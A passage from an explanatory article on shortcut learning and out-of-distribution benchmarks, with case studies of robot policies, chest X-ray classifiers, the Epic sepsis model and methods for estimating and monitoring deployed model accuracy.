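shortcut rate = crossed trials in which the robot attempts the cue's task / all crossed trials.

Here, they judged the attempt by which of the robot's two grippers closed nearest the cube, so a clumsy attempt still counts.

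| Policy | Success, cue matches | Success, cue crossed | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |

All three policies had equally poor success rates on the crossed trials, but their shortcut rates differed. SmolVLA-V1 and π0 followed the background every time, so they were doing the wrong task, as the CoinRun agent was. SmolVLA never followed the background, so in its failed trials it must have either attempted the instructed task without completing it or made no clear attempt. It lacked skill under unfamiliar conditions, which a developer would need to fix differently from the other two policies' reliance on the background.

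SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 trained on the same demonstrations and differ in the vision-language model they are built on, so the data alone don't determine whether a policy takes the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues also found a way to estimate the shortcut rate without running the robot. They take the policy's internal features h for a crossed trial and compare them with its average features in two kinds of training trial, those with the same instruction (t) and those with the same cue (c):

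action margin = (distance from h to t − distance from h to c) / distance from t to c.

A positive margin means the features are closer to those for the cue's task. Across 21 combinations of policy and camera angle, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the margin and the shortcut rate was 0.83.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the visual features, and trains the visual part of the network to make this harder. On the cube task, it raised SmolVLA's success on crossed trials from 5% to 86% and cut π0's shortcut rate from 100% to zero. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the scrubbing strength partly by success on crossed trials, a form of the test-domain validation that DomainBed's creators warned against. In a different simulator, scrubbing failed in one of three training runs of π0.5, leaving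 a shortcut rate of about 90%.

### Telling a shortcut from fragility

A test can identify a cue if following it leads to a particular wrong answer or action, and if the researchers count how often that error occurs. The tests differ a good deal in how well they meet these conditions.

| Test | What following the cue would produce | What the main score counts | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
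| HANS | "follows" for every pair | accuracy, split by correct answer | reliance on word overlap |
| GSM-NoOp | one predictable wrong number | correct answers | fragility, with examples of a cue |
| SpuriVerse | the answer the cue suggests | correct answers | some real cues, mixed with other errors |
| Medical images removed | answers better than chance | correct answers | use of some cue other than the image |
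| Medical images swapped | the old answer | correct answers | fragility |
| CoinRun | a run to the end of the level | where the agent goes | pursuit of the wrong goal |
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | differs by shift | completed tasks | fragility |
| *ControlledShifts* | no single prediction | size of the error | fragility |
| Crossed robot tasks | the cue's task | attempts at the cue's task | reliance on the cue |

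Researchers could easily strengthen some of the weaker tests by counting the wrong answers that come from a shortcut. In the kiwi problem, subtracting the small fruit gives 185, and any other wrong answer has some other cause. Counting the answers across GSM-NoOp that wrongly use the irrelevant number would give a shortcut rate. For the swapped medical images, the equivalent is the share of questions on which a model keeps its old answer. Researchers could calculate both rates from the answers that the models have already given.

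Even a directly counted shortcut rate has to be compared with the rate expected from random choice. Gerigk and colleagues have so far tested only pairs of tasks, where a policy that chose at random would have a shortcut rate of about 50%. SmolVLA-V1 averaged 45% in one simulated test, with large differences between training runs, so it is unclear from that figure alone whether it sometimes followed the cue or was just guessing. With ten tasks, random choice would match the cue only 10% of the time, and a rate of 45% would be strong evidence of a shortcut.

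## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in use

An OOD score could predict whether a model will do better than another in use, how much accuracy it will lose, and what kind of mistake it will make. A benchmark can predict one of these well but another poorly. For example, tests with artificial blur ranked training methods in nearly the same order as tests with real blur, but overstated how much the methods helped.

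"Performance in use" can also mean different things. Most of the evidence comes from tests on stored data from a new place. Fewer studies examine predictions made while people were relying on a system, and it is harder still to measure whether those people benefited. Much of the evidence is from medicine, where researchers can often use records to check a prediction later.

### Do better models stay better?

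Benchmarks seem to predict how models will rank on new data fairly well when the task stays the same. Accuracy on the line means that models usually keep their order on new data, and the robot policies tested on LIBERO mostly kept their order even as their success rates fell.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether models also keep their ranking when the task changes. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83%, on each of six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better overall, but this trend mostly disappeared among those above 70%.

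| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Points gained per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife cameras | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in cells | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use from satellites | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Ten more points on ImageNet therefore came with about one more point on the wildlife pictures and almost none on cassava leaves. The last column is better evidence than the correlations, which tend to shrink when researchers compare only models with similar scores.

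The trend on the satellite pictures is probably flat because the networks had reached the limit of what the task allows, since every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. But the eye-disease task had room for improvement. Its metric measures agreement with clinicians' grades, and a perfect score is 1. With larger images, more data and more augmentation, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890, while the winners of a public competition reached 0.936. Stronger augmentation alone could add 0.03, so changing the training helped more than choosing a network with a higher ImageNet score.

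Earlier researchers had found a strong link between ImageNet accuracy and results on 12 other datasets, all taken from the web. Fang and colleagues reproduced the link for one of these, CIFAR-10, which suggests that the kind of data explains the difference. They also found that, for every practical dataset except the satellite one, a network's average score on the others helped predict its score on that dataset, beyond what ImageNet accuracy could.

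The study used ordinary ImageNet accuracy, not scores on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, and trained the networks further on each task before testing them, so it is only indirect evidence about OOD benchmarks. Still, many of those benchmarks also consist of web photographs, and a developer who uses them to choose a model for microscope slides is similarly assuming that results on web photographs carry over to a different kind of image.

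Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shifts 2.0* that ImageNet-A, C, R and O don't represent high-risk uses in their shifts, type of data or task. One of their own benchmarks asks models to outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Models train on scans from four places in France and the Netherlands, and the OOD tests use scans from Ljubljana and Lausanne. Scores fell by more than 10 points on the OOD tests, but the better of two network designs kept its lead of about two points. In this small comparison, the ID test predicted which design would do better but not how far scores would fall.

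Even a correct overall ranking can reverse for particular patients, as it did for the chest X-rays that OODSelect picked out.

### Pneumonia and the hospital shortcut

Many medical studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

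Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at each of the other two sources. A model trained to detect pneumonia on Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

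The apparent loss is misleading because the first figure pooled X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, which made the network seem better at reading them than it was. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers scored the network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Its result in Indiana was no worse than these, although the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

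To test whether networks learn to use the hospital as a shortcut, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
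| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks rank in exactly the opposite order in Indiana from their order at the training hospitals. Indiana had so few cases that the differences between neighbouring rows could be chance, and the in-distribution tests also had different mixes of patients. But a hospital shortcut would produce this overall pattern.

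Camelyon17, the tumour benchmark with a held-out hospital, would not have revealed this shortcut, because each of its hospitals supplied equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label, as the hospital did in the X-rays. That benchmark could have shown that networks exploit such a cue, but not that X-rays contain one. X-rays do contain such cues, since a network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right.

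Scoring each hospital separately would have exposed the problem without outside data, but it would not have exposed every shortcut of this kind. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### COVID-19 and the source of the pictures

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups trained X-ray classifiers on positive cases from one source and negative cases from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such classifiers using two datasets. One combined 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. The other took both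 positive and negative cases from the Valencia region of Spain.

The classifiers did far worse on the dataset they had not trained on. DeGrave and colleagues report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for classifiers trained on one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the classifiers lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and three-fifths in the second.

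The size of the network didn't explain the gap, since simpler models had a similar one. X-rays from publications might show more obvious disease, but the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish cases as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then edited the suspected cues. In one example, they replaced the left-right marker on a negative X-ray with one from a positive X-ray. The classifier's estimate of the odds of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four had a larger effect. This is strong evidence that the marker influenced the answer, and the drop in AUC alone could not have provided it.

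DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good score at a new hospital can still depend on shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at hospitals they had not trained on. If either cue predicts COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new one, using it raises the score at the new hospital, just as using grass raises the score in the cow test with 93% agreement.

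Beam direction is a doubtful example of a cue that carries over between these datasets. Front-to-back X-rays made up 40% of negatives and 26% of positives in one dataset, but 5% of negatives and 58% of positives in the other. A classifier that learned to rely on beam direction from one dataset would therefore have lost accuracy on the other. The researchers conclude that signs of disease account for only a minority of the classifiers' performance. That may be true, but although they showed that some cues can carry over between hospitals, they did not measure how much of the external score came from them.

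Benchmarks such as Waterbirds could have given a general warning about perfectly or almost perfectly correlated cues, and a check of the training data could have identified specific ones. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to a single cue, such as image sharpness. If a detector can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

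### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's suspicion

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial program that uses electronic records to estimate a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores it had produced during 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

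The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The program did identify 183 patients with sepsis (7% of the total) who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the difference between Epic's results and the Michigan researchers' came from how each group defined the task. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its start at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and left out scores produced after a clinician had acted.

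The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 adult patients in which the tool's accuracy depended on when the researchers stopped counting its predictions.

| Predictions counted | Sepsis patient ranked above a patient without sepsis |
|---|---|
| Entire hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
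| Before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The researchers suspect that the program picks up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as tests and treatments. This would be a shortcut like the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Some of the decline could be because sepsis is harder to recognise early, but at 53%, the program gave doctors almost no useful information before they ordered a culture.

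Holding out a hospital might not reveal this shortcut, because doctors elsewhere also order cultures when they suspect sepsis, so the cue would still work there. WILDS has no task based on hospital records, and the image benchmarks have nothing comparable to a test result that arrives too late. The useful evaluation removes everything added to the record after the last point at which a prediction could help.

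Other hospitals can still differ in how hard their patients are to assess. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. A fall in AUC at such a hospital does not necessarily mean that the model relies on a shortcut.

Epic released a new version in 2022, and the developer's figures were closer to its performance in use than they had been for the earlier version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, collected its predictions as four US health systems used it, covering 227,091 hospital visits. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and the model had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems. Counting only predictions made before clinicians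 showed signs of recognising sepsis lowered the range slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, so the new version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicion than the earlier one did.

But a hospital could not work out how to use the program from the AUC alone. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have needed to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have needed a score of 37. At these thresholds, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the program gives no reliable score for them. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

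All four systems had adjusted the program to their own past data before using it, so the results don't show how it would perform without that step. The program's alerts may also have affected the labels. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

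How researchers count predictions can affect measured performance more than the choice of hospital. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same version of the program over 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. The first figure suits a hospital that reviews a patient once, and the second is closer to what someone responding to each new score would experience.

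These studies come closer to measuring performance in use than tests on stored X-rays do, but they don't measure whether the program saves lives. They also don't compare the program's results with an earlier score on a public OOD benchmark, which would directly test whether such a score predicts performance in use.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model can fail in use even if its answers are accurate. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand used a deep learning system to screen for diabetic eye disease. The system rejected about 21% of the first 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken to take good photographs, and slow internet connections delayed results. Patients whose images the system rejected might have to travel to see a specialist elsewhere.

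If such a system were right about 90% of the images it accepted, its accuracy on a test set of good photographs would be 90%, but only about 71% of all images would get a correct answer. Testing on ImageNet-C and Real Blurry Images could have shown that poor images are a problem, but those benchmarks measure wrong answers, and this system refused to answer. Observing a few clinics for a week might have revealed the effect of a slow connection or a long journey, which no image benchmark could have predicted.

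### Fairness at a second hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied whether a model that treats groups of patients fairly at one hospital also does so at others. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the task, the training method and its settings, and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere. For each disease, they measured fairness as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model missed. For the label "no finding", they compared how often the model called sick patients in each group healthy.

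Ordinary training produced large gaps. The rate of missed cases of enlarged heart, for example, differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some methods that discourage shortcuts, including group DRO, could nearly close such gaps on the Boston data without much loss of AUC.

Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, in every combination of task and patient group. Fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation ranged from 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, to −0.50 for detecting collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by both sex and race.

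A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly by average performance but wrongly by the property a hospital cares about. CelebA and the toxic-comment task in WILDS report results by group, but their groups come from the same sources as the training data. Their results can show that a gap between groups exists, but not whether closing it in one place would close it in another. Testing that across two hospitals requires group labels from the second one.

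Yang and colleagues found that models were often fairer at new hospitals when their internal features contained less information about age, race or sex. To measure this information, they froze each model's features and trained a new final layer to predict these attributes from them. Developers can do this beforehand, so it is a useful criterion for choosing between models, although a model can encode a patient's age without using it to make a diagnosis.

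### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital usually has plenty of recent X-rays before it has reliable labels for them. Researchers have proposed ways to estimate a model's accuracy from such unlabelled data.

One method of estimating accuracy in a new setting without labels uses agreement on the line, a pattern described by Christina Baek and colleagues in 2022. Researchers run several networks on ID data and on unlabelled data from the new setting. For each pair of networks, they calculate how often both give the same answer on each dataset, then plot one agreement rate against the other after the usual rescaling. When the networks' accuracies lie on a line, their agreement rates usually lie on almost the same line. Researchers can therefore estimate the line without labels and use it to convert a network's ID accuracy into an estimate of its accuracy in the new setting.

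Average thresholded confidence, which Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed in the same year, needs only one model. The researchers first choose a confidence threshold t so that the share of ID examples above it equals the model's ID accuracy. Then

estimated accuracy = new examples with confidence above t / all new examples.

For example, if a model is right on 90% of ID examples, t is the level that 90% of all ID examples exceed. If only 78% of the new examples exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

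Both methods need an assumption about how the data have changed. Two hospitals could have identical X-rays but different correct labels, and any accuracy estimate based on the X-rays alone would be the same for both. Agreement on the line assumes that networks start to disagree when they become less accurate, and average thresholded confidence assumes that confidence falls along with accuracy.

Both assumptions fail when models share a shortcut. Suppose several cow classifiers all use the background, and two of them each identify it correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors.

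| Photographs where background and label agree | Accuracy of each classifier | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (the ID test) | 93% | 96% |
| 5% | 7% | 96% |

The classifiers agree just as often when nearly all their answers are wrong, so estimating accuracy from their agreement predicts no loss of accuracy. Confidence doesn't help either. A classifier that identifies camels by the sand around them will be just as confident when it labels a cow on a beach as a camel, because the sand is equally clear in both photographs.

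Adding a classifier that uses shape would reveal the change. A classifier that follows the background perfectly would agree with the shape classifier on 86% of the in-distribution photographs but only 14% of the new ones. Finding a model that doesn't share the shortcut is difficult. Using a different architecture may not be enough, since the simpler models that DeGrave and colleagues trained had the same gap as their main network.

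Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose an estimate that needs no data from the new hospital. They train a second model on scrambled inputs, such as X-rays with their pixels in random order. Scrambling destroys the anatomy but keeps the overall mix of light and dark. If the second model still predicts the diagnosis, the researchers assume that it is using differences in how hospitals collected the data. They then subtract that advantage:

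estimated external AUC = ordinary AUC − (AUC on scrambled data − 0.5).

One network had an AUC of 0.85 on X-rays from its own hospital, and its scrambled counterpart had 0.63. The estimate is about 0.72, close to the network's AUC of 0.73 on X-rays from another hospital.

Across the paper's 11 comparisons, which also cover heart recordings, lung sounds and clinical notes, the estimates were off by about 0.05 on average, compared with 0.17 for assuming that the original AUC would hold at the new site. The improvement is less impressive because the external AUCs were all between 0.58 and 0.77. Guessing 0.70 every time would have been off by only 0.06, though nobody would have known to choose that number beforehand. For heart recordings, the method predicted an AUC of 0.52, but the actual AUC was 0.70.

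Models trained on scrambled data scored close to chance on scrambled data from other sites, which supports the idea that the cues they used were specific to the training site. But scrambling also makes some shortcuts, such as a metal marker or a chest tube, unrecognisable, so the estimate can miss a model's reliance on them. The method also treats overall brightness as spurious, though it may include a real sign of disease.

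### Testing on site and watching for changes

A team that plans to use a model can get more direct evidence by labelling a small sample of its own data. The sample should represent the cases the model will be used on, including poor-quality images and patients whom a curated dataset would exclude. The labels should come from a reliable source independent of the model's answers.

How precisely a test measures a model's performance depends more on the number of disease cases than on the total number of patients. If a model catches 60% of cases, a test with 100 cases estimates that share to within about 10 percentage points. When about 3% of patients have sepsis, a test needs roughly 3,000 hospital stays to include 100 cases. The Indiana test set had 3,807 X-rays but only 39 cases of pneumonia, which is why its result was so uncertain.

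A random sample also contains few of the cases that expose a shortcut, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no chest tube. The team can add a separate set of these cases and report that result on its own. The random sample estimates average performance, and the additional set shows whether a suspected cue misleads the model.

In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. They also suggest asking clinicians which irrelevant cues a model might use. A nurse or radiographer may know that one ward has a different scanner, which a researcher working from stored images could easily miss.

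The team can first run the model on incoming patients without showing staff its answers, so that it doesn't influence their decisions. This tests the model on data as it really arrives, including missing results and rejected images. Each prediction should use only the information available at that moment. The team can also use these results to choose the alert threshold, which matters when one hospital needs a threshold of 14 and another needs 37.

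A good early result can become outdated. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which extended almost a year later. The periods overlapped, so time may not be the only reason for the drop, but it could not have been caused by a change of hospital, which is what external tests usually check.

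Without labels, a team can still track how many images the system rejects, how many alerts it raises and how its scores are distributed, and investigate sudden changes. These checks can miss a shared shortcut for the same reason that the unlabelled estimates do, so the team also needs to label a random sample regularly. Checking only the patients who triggered alerts would reveal false alarms but none of the cases the model missed.

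The team should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the model or retrain it. If the team labels 200 new examples a month, a model that is right 90% of the time will usually score between 86% and 94%, so a single month at 87% is weak evidence of a problem. Three in a row would justify an investigation.
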